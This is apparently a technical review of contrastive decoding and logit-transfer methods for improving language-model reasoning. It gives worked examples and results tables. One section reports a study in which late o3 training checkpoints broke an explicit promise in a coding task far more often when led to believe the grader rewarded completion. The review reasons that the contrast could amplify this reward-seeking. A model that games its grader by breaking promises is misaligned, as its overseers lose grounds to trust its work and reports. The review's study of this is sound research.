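| Answer | Starting model | Tuned model | Half the penalty, exact | Contrast by token, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, correct | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Algebra, slip | 25% | 12.5% | 5.6% | 5% |
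| Estimate | 50% | 50% | 44.4% | 50% |

The starting and tuned models both choose algebra half the time. Their ratio at that first choice is 1, so the contrast leaves the probability of algebra at 50%. With half the penalty, the model would choose algebra 56% of the time, because it would slip less often and algebra would be more likely to succeed. The token-by-token rule reduces the slips but doesn't adjust the earlier choice to account for them. The gap is small in this example, but a long solution contains many such choices.

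Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by retraining models with different penalties. They tuned a small model to summarize Reddit posts, varied λ from 0.5 to 10, and used Google's PaLM 2 to compare summaries of 1,000 posts. The realigned models performed much like the retrained ones, even at λ above 1, where the rule extrapolates. Some of these settings beat the original tuned model, whose penalty had apparently been too strong.

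Very high values of λ made the output worse. At λ = 10, or β = 9, a chatbot asked how to make a fake credit card still refused, but it ran words together and became incoherent. At λ = 5, a model asked to rewrite a list of arguments in natural prose copied them word for word and added stray characters. The model had been rewarded for not inventing claims, and copying is a safe way to avoid inventing them. In a simpler experiment, where the reward depended only on a summary's length, the summaries got worse overall as they earned more reward.

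These are failures of the reward, and the contrast reproduces them. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which applies the same method to image diffusion, found that mixtures of the two models, with λ between 0 and 1, were the most stable, but contrastive decoding always uses values of λ outside that range.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* measured how reward changes with contrast strength. The researchers contrasted each of two 3-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen, with its version from before preference tuning. The implicit reward rose steadily with the contrast, as expected from the algebra. The explicit reward, which doesn't come from the two models' probabilities, was high at strengths equivalent to β = 1 and above and dropped sharply at weaker strengths. The contrast therefore improved the answers on a separate measure, although the prompts tested general helpfulness, not multi-step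 reasoning. Answer length hardly changed, so it doesn't explain the gain.

The reward interpretation fits any pair of models if we define the "reward" as the log-ratio between them, but then it only renames their difference. Nobody tuned the 1.5B LLaMA into the 65B one, so the difference between them doesn't correspond to a reward anyone chose. Even some tuned models don't quite fit. DAPO-32B, for example, was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty.

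### A theorem for RLVR, and what it leaves open

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* proves a related result that needs no penalty. It treats each complete answer to a prompt as a single option with its own logit, which training can change without affecting any other. At every step, an idealized algorithm called natural policy gradient adds

step size × (reward for this answer − current average reward)

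to each answer's logit. The theorem states that some β above 0 exists at which contrasting the trained model with its starting point gives at least as high an average reward as the trained model alone. The two are equal only if all answers earn the same reward.

The proof uses the gap between two answers' logits. Subtracting one answer's change from the other's cancels the current average reward, which is the same for both. After any number of steps, the gap has therefore changed in proportion to the difference in the two answers' rewards. Better answers have always gained more than worse ones, so a small further step in the same direction raises the average reward.

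A stronger result than the theorem holds in this setting. Every training step widens the gaps by the same amount, so a contrast of strength β after t steps gives exactly the model that training would reach after (1 + β) × t steps. If real models behaved this way, every positive β would help, but a contrast of only 0.1 lowered ORZ-32B's accuracy on Minerva.

In a real model, all answers share the same weights, so raising the probability of one also changes the probabilities of others. The practical method also contrasts individual tokens, while the theorem concerns complete answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the proof relies on an idealized update, and that real RLVR hardly changes most tokens. This is partly why they contrast only the tokens where the two models clearly disagree.

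The theorem also concerns the training reward, which can differ from the truth. In RLVR on mathematics, the reward closely matches the correctness of the final answer, but it also rewards mistaken steps in a solution that reaches the right number, and the contrast then strengthens those steps too. On prompts unlike those in training, there may be no reward for the theorem to apply to.

### Extrapolating to a larger model

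For models of different sizes, Chang and colleagues offer another interpretation. They assume that each token's logit changes along a straight line as the logarithm of model size grows. The contrast then extends the line beyond the strong model by β times the distance between the two models, and it produces the logits of a hypothetical model of size

strong size × (strong size / weak size)^β

For LLaMA-65B and the 1.5B weak model, β = 0.5 corresponds to a model with about 430 billion parameters, and β = 1 to one with 2.8 trillion. Extrapolating that far may be why β = 1 hurt LLaMA-65B. Chang and colleagues also use the formula to explain why the two models should come from the same family. If the models learned from different data, the contrast also extends that difference and reverses any bias the weak model has.

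One can check the formula against O'Brien and Lewis's GSM8K scores. With β = 0.5, LLaMA-7B should perform like a 15B model. It scored 13.6%, up from 10.7% without contrastive decoding, while the actual 13B model scored 17.0%. With β = 1, it should perform like a 33B model, but it scored 11.0%, while the 30B model scored 35.2%. Contrastive decoding gave less than half of the gain from a modest increase in size and almost none of the gain from a large one, so the straight line is at best a local approximation.

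Chang and colleagues describe a failure of contrastive decoding that they call "obvious blindness". Their example is a simple question whose clues point to bees. Both models give the obvious answer, "Bees", a high probability, but only the larger one also gives some probability to "Invertebrates". Because the rarer word gains more with model size, the contrast can rank it first, even though many invertebrates can't fly and so don't fit the clues.

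Suppose, for illustration, that both models give "Bees" 0.60, while "Invertebrates" gets 0.10 from the strong model and 0.005 from the weak one. At β = 1, the weights are 0.60² / 0.60 = 0.60 for "Bees" and 0.10² / 0.005 = 2.0 for "Invertebrates", so "Invertebrates" wins. The plausibility mask doesn't remove it, since 0.10 is above the cutoff of 0.06. At β = 0.5, the weights are 0.60 and 0.45, so "Bees" stays ahead. Both models were right before the contrast was applied, so this failure differs from the example at the start of the section.

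The underlying problem is that a probability can't keep rising in a straight line. An easy answer levels off early because even small models know it, while a rare alternative may still be climbing from almost nothing. The remedy that Chang and colleagues propose, asymptotic probability decoding (APD), uses models of intermediate sizes to estimate where each token's probability levels off:

1. Run every available size of the model on some training text and record the probabilities of the likely next tokens.
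2. Fit each token's probabilities with an exponential curve that flattens as size increases.
3. Fine-tune the weak model until subtracting its scores from the strong model's gives the probabilities at which the curves flatten.

The second and third steps happen together in a single training run. When generating text, the user subtracts the modified weak model's scores in the usual way, so APD costs no more to run than contrastive decoding. Chang and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of open models, with 6.9 billion parameters for the strong model and 70 million for the weak one. These are the accuracies on commonsense and science questions, in percent:

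| Test | 6.9B alone | Contrastive decoding | APD | 12B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 67.1 | 68.5 | 66.0 |
| QASC, with relevant facts | 85.6 | 86.2 | 87.4 | 84.5 |
| QASC, question only | 62.1 | 63.3 | 63.2 | 63.0 |
| ARC | 69.2 | 69.9 | 69.8 | 71.9 |
| SocialIQA | 66.2 | 68.8 | 69.1 | 69.1 |

The two QASC rows are the most useful because they contain the same questions at two levels of difficulty. APD beat contrastive decoding when the prompt included facts that made the question easy, but made no difference without those facts. This is the expected result if the ordinary contrast goes wrong mainly on easy answers. The margins are small, though, and the researchers chose the best contrast strength separately for each method and test. They also left out questions whose right answer was not among the strong model's top 20 tokens.

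In free text, APD reduced factual errors but increased repetition. With OPT models at one sampling setting, the share of names that didn't appear in the relevant Wikipedia pages fell from 36.0% to 32.3%, while the share of badly repetitive texts rose from 2.5% to 5.2%. Chang and colleagues did not test APD on multi-step reasoning. APD is also less convenient than standard contrastive decoding, because it requires training the weak model first, which takes several sizes of the same model.

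### Everything else that training changed

In practice, the difference between the models includes everything that training changed, though all three explanations treat it as a single thing, such as skill, reward or scale. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) used this in *Reading the Finetuning Prior* to find out what a model had learned in fine-tuning, with a method they call contrastive decoding diffing.

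Brzozowski and colleagues used models that other researchers had fine-tuned on invented documents containing false facts, on subjects ranging from cake baking to Roman concrete. Five subjects and four base models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, gave 20 combinations. The fine-tuned model served as the strong one and the original as the weak one, with β = 1 and α = 0.1. They left out the usual chat format and started each text with either nothing or a single word such as "The" or "In". An opening this vague gives the original model almost no information about what should follow, so fine-tuning has the most influence on the text.

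For each combination, a language model summarized 50 such texts, and a grader scored the summary from 1 to 5 by how many of the planted details it contained. A score of 4 required at least two exact names, numbers or mechanisms. The average score was 4 or higher for 16 of the 20 combinations, although the openings gave no hint of the subject.

The subtraction wasn't always essential for the smallest models. Gemma-3-1B averaged 3.7 with β = 0, so much of the content appeared without it. Qwen3-32B averaged only 1.8 without the contrast and 4.4 with β = 2 and no mask, so at least in the large model, the contrast brought out content that ordinary sampling mostly didn't.

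The texts also mentioned a fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez in all five subjects, as a baking researcher in one and the head of a drug-approval committee in another. Nobody had meant to teach this name, but the language model that wrote the training documents had kept reusing it. For four of the five subjects, it appeared in 25% to 56% of those documents, and the contrast recovered it along with the planted facts.

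The same β that strengthens a useful skill would also strengthen an accident like this one. These models had been narrowly fine-tuned, and the openings were chosen to expose it, so a model would not normally mention Dr. Rodriguez when solving a mathematics problem. But the contrast cannot separate the changes developers wanted from those they didn't. Brzozowski and colleagues note that other researchers have already used the same subtraction to make rare undesired behavior in tuned models easier to find.

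This matters for RLVR because reinforcement learning may teach a model to aim for whatever its grading program rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise.

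| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed wishes shifted the early checkpoint's results by 16 percentage points and the late checkpoint's by 78. Across 14 coding evaluations of programming-style preferences, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

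If the late checkpoint were the strong model and the early one the weak model, contrastive decoding might amplify this tendency along with any gain in problem-solving. This is an inference, since Højmark and colleagues never subtracted one checkpoint's scores from another's, and it could be wrong if the tendency depends on long chains of reasoning that a small change at each token doesn't affect much. Accuracy on mathematics problems probably wouldn't show whether the tendency had grown, because the answer that pleases the grader on those problems is usually the right one. A direct test would be to repeat the promise task with contrastive decoding and measure whether the gap between the two copies widens as β increases.

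## Producing the weaker prediction from a single model

Running a second model takes memory and time, and a suitable one may not exist. Several methods instead get both predictions from one model, either by reading the weaker prediction from an early stage of the model's computation or by running the model again on a different input. O'Brien and Lewis gained only one point when they produced the weaker prediction by prompting the model with incorrect worked examples, but later methods produce more useful weak predictions.

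### Earlier layers

A model's final matrix normally converts the last layer's output into logits, but it can also be applied to an earlier layer's output, which has the same size. Because each layer adds to the representation instead of replacing it, this usually gives a cruder version of the final prediction. *DoLa* subtracts this cruder prediction from the final one.

Its example concerns the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is fairly probable in every layer, while the probability of the right answer, "Olympia", rises only in the later ones. Suppose the last layer gives "Seattle" 0.45 and "Olympia" 0.35, and an early layer gives them 0.40 and 0.02. Dividing the last layer's probabilities by the early layer's gives 1.1 for "Seattle" and 17.5 for "Olympia", so the contrast picks "Olympia".

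For each new token, DoLa takes three steps:

1. Compute a prediction from every second layer within a fixed range.
2. Select the layer whose prediction differs most from the final one, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions.
3. Subtract that layer's log-probabilities from the final ones, with a plausibility mask of α = 0.1.

The third step is the 2022 version of contrastive decoding. A validation set determines the range of layers. For short factual questions it picked the top layers, but for mathematics it picked the bottom half of LLaMA-7B and the bottom quarter of LLaMA-65B. These are the accuracies with greedy decoding, in percent:

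| Test and method | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, ordinary | 10.8 | 16.7 | 33.8 | 51.2 |
| GSM8K, DoLa | 10.5 | 18.0 | 35.5 | 54.0 |
| StrategyQA, ordinary | 60.1 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| StrategyQA, DoLa | 64.1 | 67.6 | 72.1 | 72.9 |

With DoLa, the 65B model gained about half as much on GSM8K as it did in O'Brien and Lewis's experiments with a small weak model. DoLa did better on StrategyQA, where all four models improved. It tended to produce repetitive text in long solutions, so the researchers added a penalty on repeated tokens. The same penalty lowered the scores of ordinary decoding.

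The choice of layer matters. With randomly chosen layers, the three larger models did worse than ordinary decoding on a test of factual completions, although the 7B model did slightly better. DoLa also failed on GPT-2 Medium, where accuracy on one part of that test fell from 41.0% to 22.2%. The paper attributes this to the layers of a small model containing knowledge that is too similar. *The Benefits of Bad Advice* (Gera, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) had contrasted the layers of GPT-2 models shortly before, but according to *DoLa*, that method requires training a separate output matrix for the early layers.

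DoLa often selects the bottom layer, layer 0. On news text, LLaMA-7B's layer 0 differed most from the final prediction for 76% of ordinary tokens and 36% of tokens in names. Layer 0 represents only the latest token, before any layer has added context. At those positions, DoLa subtracts a guess based on a single token, and such a guess can't share the large model's mistakes about a mathematics problem. Subtracting it may still help by penalizing bland continuations.

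*Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that DoLa works poorly on multilingual reasoning. The paper instead produces its weak prediction by skipping a block of layers but keeping the top ones, which shape the final output.

In *ALW*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) adjust the contrast between shallow and deep layers as the model generates text, because they think noise builds up from layer to layer and makes predictions unstable. They report a 48% improvement for LLaMA-7B on GSM8K. This must be a relative gain, which would raise a starting score near 11% to about 16%. LLaMA-65B gained 5.2 percentage points on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In their survey of decoding methods, Wang and colleagues describe another variant that extrapolates token probabilities past the last layer.

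### Earlier passes through a repeated block

A looped language model runs the same few layers many times before it produces a token. Huginn-0125, for example, has two opening layers, a block of four layers that it runs 32 times, and two closing layers, so it applies 132 layers in total using the weights of eight. Every pass refines the same representation, so an early pass is a natural source for the weak prediction.

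Yu, So and Park (2026), in *LoopCD*, score each token by

log p_last pass − λ log p_early pass

with a mask of α = 0.1. This ranks tokens in the same order as β = λ / (1 − λ), so their setting of λ = 0.3 for Huginn corresponds to β = 0.43. They also tested Ouro-1.4B, which makes four passes, with λ = 0.2 (β = 0.25). The table shows accuracy with one fixed setting per model:

| Test | Huginn, greedy | Huginn, LoopCD | Ouro, greedy | Ouro, LoopCD |
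|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 33.2 | 36.4 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 13.6 | 15.6 | 50.2 | 51.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 24.4 | 30.5 | 69.5 | 71.3 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.7 | 42.1 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| StrategyQA | 54.0 | 55.2 | 64.0 | 64.7 |

Huginn's gains persisted when Yu and colleagues repeated the tests with four random starting states. Ouro's gains are small, and its 1.8-point gain on HumanEval amounts to three problems. The paper's main results are higher, including 81.1% for Ouro on GSM8K, because Yu and colleagues chose the best of several settings for each test.

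On GSM8K, Huginn did best when the weak prediction came from pass 8. Pass 4 gave 35.4%, pass 12 gave 34.4%, and passes 16 and 20 gave 33.5% and 32.9%, about the same as no contrast. Ulm and colleagues found a similar pattern with checkpoints, where very early and very late ones worked badly.

Yu and colleagues also ran a control that many studies of contrastive decoding lack. They added random noise to the last pass and subtracted the resulting prediction instead of the early one. On GSM8K, this left Huginn at 33.4% and lowered Ouro to 77.0%, so subtracting a worse prediction isn't enough to produce the gain. However, they tested the control with only one noise level and one contrast strength, while they could choose from six or nine settings for the main LoopCD results.

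### When the last passes are wrong

For most tokens, the model's lead for its final choice grows from pass to pass. At about 11% of tokens, which Yu and colleagues call "hard" tokens, the lead peaks early, often around pass 8, and then shrinks by more than 1.5 logits. Because the early pass gives the chosen token a larger lead than the last pass does, subtracting the early prediction reduces that token's lead, which helps if the token is wrong.

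In one failure, Huginn had to write 43 × 3 = 129. After the "1", both passes correctly preferred "2", but the early pass was slightly surer of it, so the contrast penalized "2" and promoted a comma, and the model wrote 1,293. Across GSM8K, the contrast repaired 1.49 solutions for each one it broke. Given the net gain, it repaired about 130 solutions and broke about 90.

Subtracting an early pass can also fail when that pass has the right token and a late pass replaces it with a wrong one, because the subtraction then moves the model even further from the right token. To see how common this is, Yu and colleagues looked for tokens where the top choice changed during the last 16 passes. They found such changes at 2.5% of tokens in correct solutions and 3.0% in wrong ones. They then replaced the final choice at these positions with the most frequent alternative from the same 16 passes and let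 the model continue. This corrected 9.9% of the wrong solutions and spoiled 23.9% of the correct ones.

They conclude that late changes help more often than they harm, which supports using the last pass as the strong prediction. But Huginn solves only a third of the problems. If each rate is a share of its own group, the replacement would repair about 7 of the 67 wrong solutions and break about 8 of the 33 right ones in every 100 problems. These numbers are nearly equal, so at these positions the last pass seems only slightly more reliable than the earlier passes whose predictions it changes.

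### A damaged context

The placeholder method of Tang and colleagues, called confidence-driven contrastive decoding (CCD), works with ordinary models. It keeps two versions of the solution, one intact and one damaged:

1. Measure the model's confidence at each token by averaging −log p over its k most probable tokens. The average is high when one token dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities.
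2. Compare this value with the recent ones in a sliding window. If it is unusually high, put a meaningless placeholder in the second version of the text instead of the token.
3. If it is unusually low, subtract the logits for the damaged text from those for the intact text, using O'Brien and Lewis's formula. At all other positions, sample normally.

Tang and colleagues want the weak prediction to be as uncertain as possible. Later predictions tend to rely on high-confidence tokens, so blanking those out leaves the model less certain than blanking out tokens of medium or low confidence.

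Averaged over the four mathematics competitions, the scores were:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Guidance from *Less is More* | CCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.4 | 61.6 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.6 | 69.9 | 70.3 |

The guidance method gets its weak prediction by adding the words "OUTPUT ERROR" to the text. For the two larger models, its results are within half a point of those from the method that uses placeholders. If such different weak predictions work about equally well, the benefit may come mostly from sharpening the model's choice at uncertain tokens, not from anything specific to the placeholders.

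The gains on AIME 2025 are also smaller without tuning. Tang and colleagues tried four pairs of confidence thresholds on that competition and reported the best pair for each model, which gave gains of 4.2, 3.8 and 5.0 points. The average gains over all four pairs were 2.3, 1.8 and 4.1 points. With one pair, Qwen3-8B scored the same as with ordinary sampling.

CCD made Qwen3-8B's solutions substantially shorter on AIME 2024 and 2025, with fewer words like "wait" and "alternatively". On the other two competitions, solution length hardly changed, so the output limit can't explain the gains of about three points there.

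### A different instruction

The two runs can also differ only in the system prompt, the standing instruction that tells a chat model how to behave. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, compute

custom-prompt logit + β × (custom-prompt logit − default-prompt logit)

where the default prompt is something like "You are a helpful assistant". The prediction under the default prompt takes the place of the weak one, although it is no less capable. The subtraction amplifies whatever the custom prompt changed.

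One of their tests asked models to answer mathematics questions as a student of low or high proficiency. Told to play the weak student, Qwen-2.5-14B still got 91.0% right. With β = 1 its accuracy fell to 31.5%, and with β = 2 to 11.0%, which is what the instruction asked for. The results for the strong student are more relevant to reasoning:

| Model, playing a strong student | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
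|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.0 | 89.5 | 83.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 92.5 | 90.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 89.0 | 88.0 | 81.5 |

Amplifying an instruction to be good at mathematics lowered accuracy in nine of ten cases. Both predictions come from the same weights and draw on the same knowledge, so the contrast between them reflects a difference in behavior, not additional skill. A model can act less capable than it is, but amplifying an instruction can't give it an ability it lacks.

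The method improves behavior such as instruction following when the contrast is moderate. On IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys instructions about length and format, β = 1 raised strict accuracy by 1.1 to 8.5 points. At β = 2, four of the five models did worse than with no contrast.

A well-chosen opposing prompt reduces side effects. Dong and colleagues instructed models to answer only questions in one field, such as medicine, but Llama-3.1-8B refused only 18% of off-topic questions. Contrasting the instruction with the default prompt at β = 1 raised this to 61%, but the share of legitimate questions the model accepted fell from 99% to 73%. When they replaced the default prompt with one describing an overly helpful assistant that answers everything, and set β = 3, the model refused 63% of off-topic questions and still accepted 96% of legitimate ones. However, with the overly helpful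 prompt it refused only 5% of off-topic questions written to trick it, compared with 15% with the default prompt.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Weak prediction | Where the contrast acts | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa | An early layer | Every token | 1% to 8% more time |
| LoopCD | An early pass through the loop | Every token | 1% to 2% lower speed |
| CCD | The same model with parts of its text blanked out | Uncertain tokens | A second cache and further computation |
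| System-prompt contrast | The same model with another instruction | Every token | About twice the computation |

If contrastive decoding depends on the weak prediction exaggerating the strong one's errors, LoopCD seems most likely to meet that condition. Its two predictions come from the same weights and the same text, and the early pass is sometimes overconfident in the token that the last pass selects. The direct evidence is thin, however, because this overconfidence was only slightly more common in wrong solutions (11.1% of tokens) than in correct ones (9.4%). DoLa's lowest layers contain too little information to make the same mistakes as the whole model, and CCD is designed to produce a vague prediction rather than a wrong one. With system prompts, the user chooses which fault the second prediction displays, but must be able to describe it.

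LoopCD also provides the clearest test of whether to apply the contrast everywhere. On GSM8K, applying it only to hard tokens, a tenth of the total, raised Huginn's accuracy by 2.5 points. Applying it only to the rest raised accuracy by 1.4 points, and applying it to all tokens raised it by 3.2. The hard tokens gave most of the gain, much as with Huang and colleagues' gate between checkpoints, but the easy ones still contributed. The contrast changed the top choice at 8.8% of hard tokens and 0.8% of easy ones, but easy tokens are so much more common that they account for over 40% of the changes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, use reinforcement learning to train a policy that decides when to contrast layers, so their method is no longer training-free.

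Methods that reuse one run need far less compute than those that need two. DoLa and LoopCD only have to apply the output matrix to a representation the model has already computed. Early exit nearly doubles Huginn's speed by stopping the loop once the representation settles, but LoopCD loses most of its benefit when combined with it. On GSM8K, early exit alone scored 33.7%, and adding LoopCD raised this only to 34.1%.

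CCD's overhead seems larger than Tang and colleagues suggest when they describe it as minimal. A transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache, and CCD keeps a second cache of the same size for the damaged text. Beyond the first layer, those results depend on all the preceding text, so the model has to process the damaged text separately. It can do this in batches between uncertain tokens, which saves time, but the total arithmetic should still approach that of two runs. On AIME, shorter solutions offset some of the extra computation. Tang and colleagues report the length of solutions but not how long they took to generate.

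### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these papers tests its weak prediction against an earlier checkpoint of the same model. *DoLa* compares layers with separately trained smaller models. Yu and colleagues compare LoopCD with greedy decoding, the guidance method, random noise, and a method that has the model pick the best of its own four answers. Tang and colleagues compare CCD only with ordinary sampling and the guidance method. Dong and colleagues compare their method with ordinary prompting.

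It is unclear whether an early layer or pass is a good substitute for an early checkpoint. An early layer or pass gives the finished model's prediction partway through its computation, whereas an early checkpoint gives the prediction of a model that has had less training. A mistake that the model learned in pretraining and only partly unlearned later might be obvious in the checkpoint's predictions but not appear in those from early layers.

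The public Olmo 3 checkpoints would allow a direct comparison of these methods. Researchers could take one finished model and one set of problems, and subtract in turn the predictions from an early layer, from the same model with a damaged context, and from an earlier checkpoint. They could tune β for each method on problems outside the test set. They should also include a majority vote that uses the same total computation.

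## Guiding a larger model with small ones at inference time

The methods in the last two sections subtract a worse prediction from a better one. Small models can also help a large one by adding something to it. In logit transfer, one adds the change that tuning made in a small model's logits to those of a larger, untuned model:

large + strength × (small tuned − small untuned)

The small tuned model is often called the guide. The strength, written as α or λ, is usually 1. All three models receive the same text at every step, and their weights stay fixed.

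The small pair supplies the direction, meaning which tokens tuning made more or less likely in this context. The large model supplies the knowledge, since its own scores decide between tokens that tuning left alone. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the strength is 1:

| Model | Log-odds of the right token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Large | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Small, untuned | −2.0 | 0.12 |
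| Small, tuned | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Large + (small tuned − small untuned) | 2.0 | 0.88 |

Tuning raised the small model's value by 2.5, and adding that to the large model's −0.5 gives 2.0. This is better than the value from any of the three models alone because the large model started closer to the right answer than the small one did.

The tuned small model can help even when it chooses the wrong token. If tuning had raised its log-odds only to −1.0, it would still choose wrongly, but the shift of 1.0 would raise the large model's log-odds to 0.5, a probability of 0.62. Guidance can also make the large model choose the wrong token when all three models prefer the right one. Suppose the log-odds are 1.0 for the large model, 3.0 for the untuned small model and 1.5 for the tuned one. The shift is then −1.5, which lowers the large model's log-odds to −0.5. Tuning could cause this error by making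 the small model less confident in a token it had strongly preferred.

Logit transfer copies whatever the tuning changed, so the same arithmetic can carry harmful changes as well as useful ones.

### Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues introduced emulated fine-tuning in 2023 in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models Using Small Language Models*. The method uses an implicit reward, which is the log-ratio between the probabilities a tuned model and its starting point assign to the same text. This ratio can be computed from one pair of models and used to steer another model, so the pretraining of one model size can be combined with the fine-tuning of another. More pretraining scale mostly made answers more factual, while more fine-tuning scale mostly made them more helpful, which fits the view that pretraining supplies knowledge and fine-tuning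 supplies direction.

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* built on *DExperts*, earlier work on reducing toxicity, to reach the same sum in 2024. Across tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety, proxy-tuning with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models closed 88% of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and the chat version that Meta tuned directly.

Most later papers report the same measure, the share of the gap recovered:

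(guided − untuned large) / (directly tuned large − untuned large)

It says how close logit transfer comes to tuning the large model, but leaves out how well the guide does by itself.

### Transferring the effect of reinforcement learning

Chat tuning changes tone and format, which a small model can plausibly transfer to a large one. Whether it can also transfer better reasoning is less obvious. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that it can, because reinforcement learning mostly brings out behaviors the base model already has, such as checking a result or trying another approach, and these should look similar at every model size.

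To test the premise, they took 50 solutions that an RLVR-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B had written to MATH problems and fed them to the base model token by token. The base model's top choice matched the next token 95.2% of the time and differed at about 30 tokens in a solution of average length. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that a minority of tokens accounts for most of the benefit of RLVR.

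They then guided Qwen2.5 base models with smaller pairs from the same family, using published RLVR-trained models and a strength of 1. These are the accuracies of the 32B model, averaged over 32 samples per problem except for the base model:

| Test | Base model | With 1.5B pair | With 7B pair | With 14B pair | RLVR-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
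| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 54.7 | 58.4 | 65.2 | 69.6 |
| Minerva | 21.0 | 25.1 | 32.0 | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1 | 36.7 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 44.9 |
| GSM8K | 93.1 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.7 |

Larger pairs helped more on every test. With the 14B pair, the guided model came within two points of the RLVR-trained model on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and GSM8K and passed it on Minerva, but it was 4.4 points behind on AMC 2023 and more than nine points behind on AIME 2024. The 1.5B results may understate how much a pair that size can help, because its guide was trained with a different prompt from the one used in this experiment.

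The base model's scores come from a single greedy run, while every other column uses sampling. Its 3.3% on AIME 2024 is one problem out of 30, so any share of the gap on that test depends on a very noisy baseline.

The method also worked on Llama 3.1, where an 8B pair raised the 70B base model from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K and from 26.2% to 33.1% on MATH-500. The model gained 1.2 to 4.4 points on the other four tests. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the guide had trained on problems like those in GSM8K and MATH-500. On three programming tests, a 7B pair raised a 14B model's average from 62.1% to 66.5%.

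The transfer recovered more of the gap when the small pair's logit change pointed more closely in the same direction as the change RLVR had made in the large model. Adding together the changes from the 1.5B, 7B and 14B pairs worked less well than using the 14B pair alone, scoring about 75.6% on MATH-500 compared with 80.7%.

*Logit Grafting* (2026) reports higher recovery from a smaller pair. Adding a 1.5B model's change to a 7B base model of the same family recovered 84% to 92% of the gap to the fully tuned 7B model on mathematics tests. The addition changed only 4% to 13% of generated tokens, mostly where the model was uncertain. The guided 7B model beat the 1.5B guide "in several settings", which implies that it did not in others.

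### Transferring long reasoning

The models in *RAST* wrote fairly short solutions, around 600 tokens on MATH-500. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) introduced ThinkLogit, a method intended to give a large model the much longer style of a reasoning model, with frequent expressions of doubt and second attempts. The large model was Qwen2.5-32B, and the guide was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is 21 times smaller. DeepSeek made the guide by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, so Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B served as the untuned model.

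The table gives the average accuracy over eight samples per problem, with a limit of 8,192 tokens:

| Test | Guide alone | Large model alone | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 |

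Zhang and colleagues summarize this as a 21.5% improvement over the large model. That figure is relative; the average rose 7.5 percentage points, from 35.0 to 42.5.

The science and programming results are the best evidence that the two sources of information complement each other. On these tests, the guide scored eight to twelve points below the large 32B model, yet it raised the large model's score by about five points. On AIME 2025, by contrast, the guided model beat the guide by only one correct answer out of 240, so the large model contributed almost nothing.

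Longer output alone does not explain the gains. The researchers also lengthened the large model's solutions by replacing its stopping token with words like "Wait", and by putting one long worked solution in the prompt. With either method, accuracy was generally lower than with ThinkLogit and sometimes lower than the large model's accuracy on its own.

Logit transfer normally needs a shared vocabulary. One workaround is to match each token in one vocabulary to the most similarly spelled token in the other, which is done only once per pair of vocabularies. With this mapping, the same Qwen guide improved large models from the Llama, OLMo and EXAONE families on MATH-500, by up to 25.9 points for EXAONE. *Logit Grafting* used a similar mapping and a 1.5B Qwen pair to raise LLaMA-3-8B's GSM8K accuracy by 15%.

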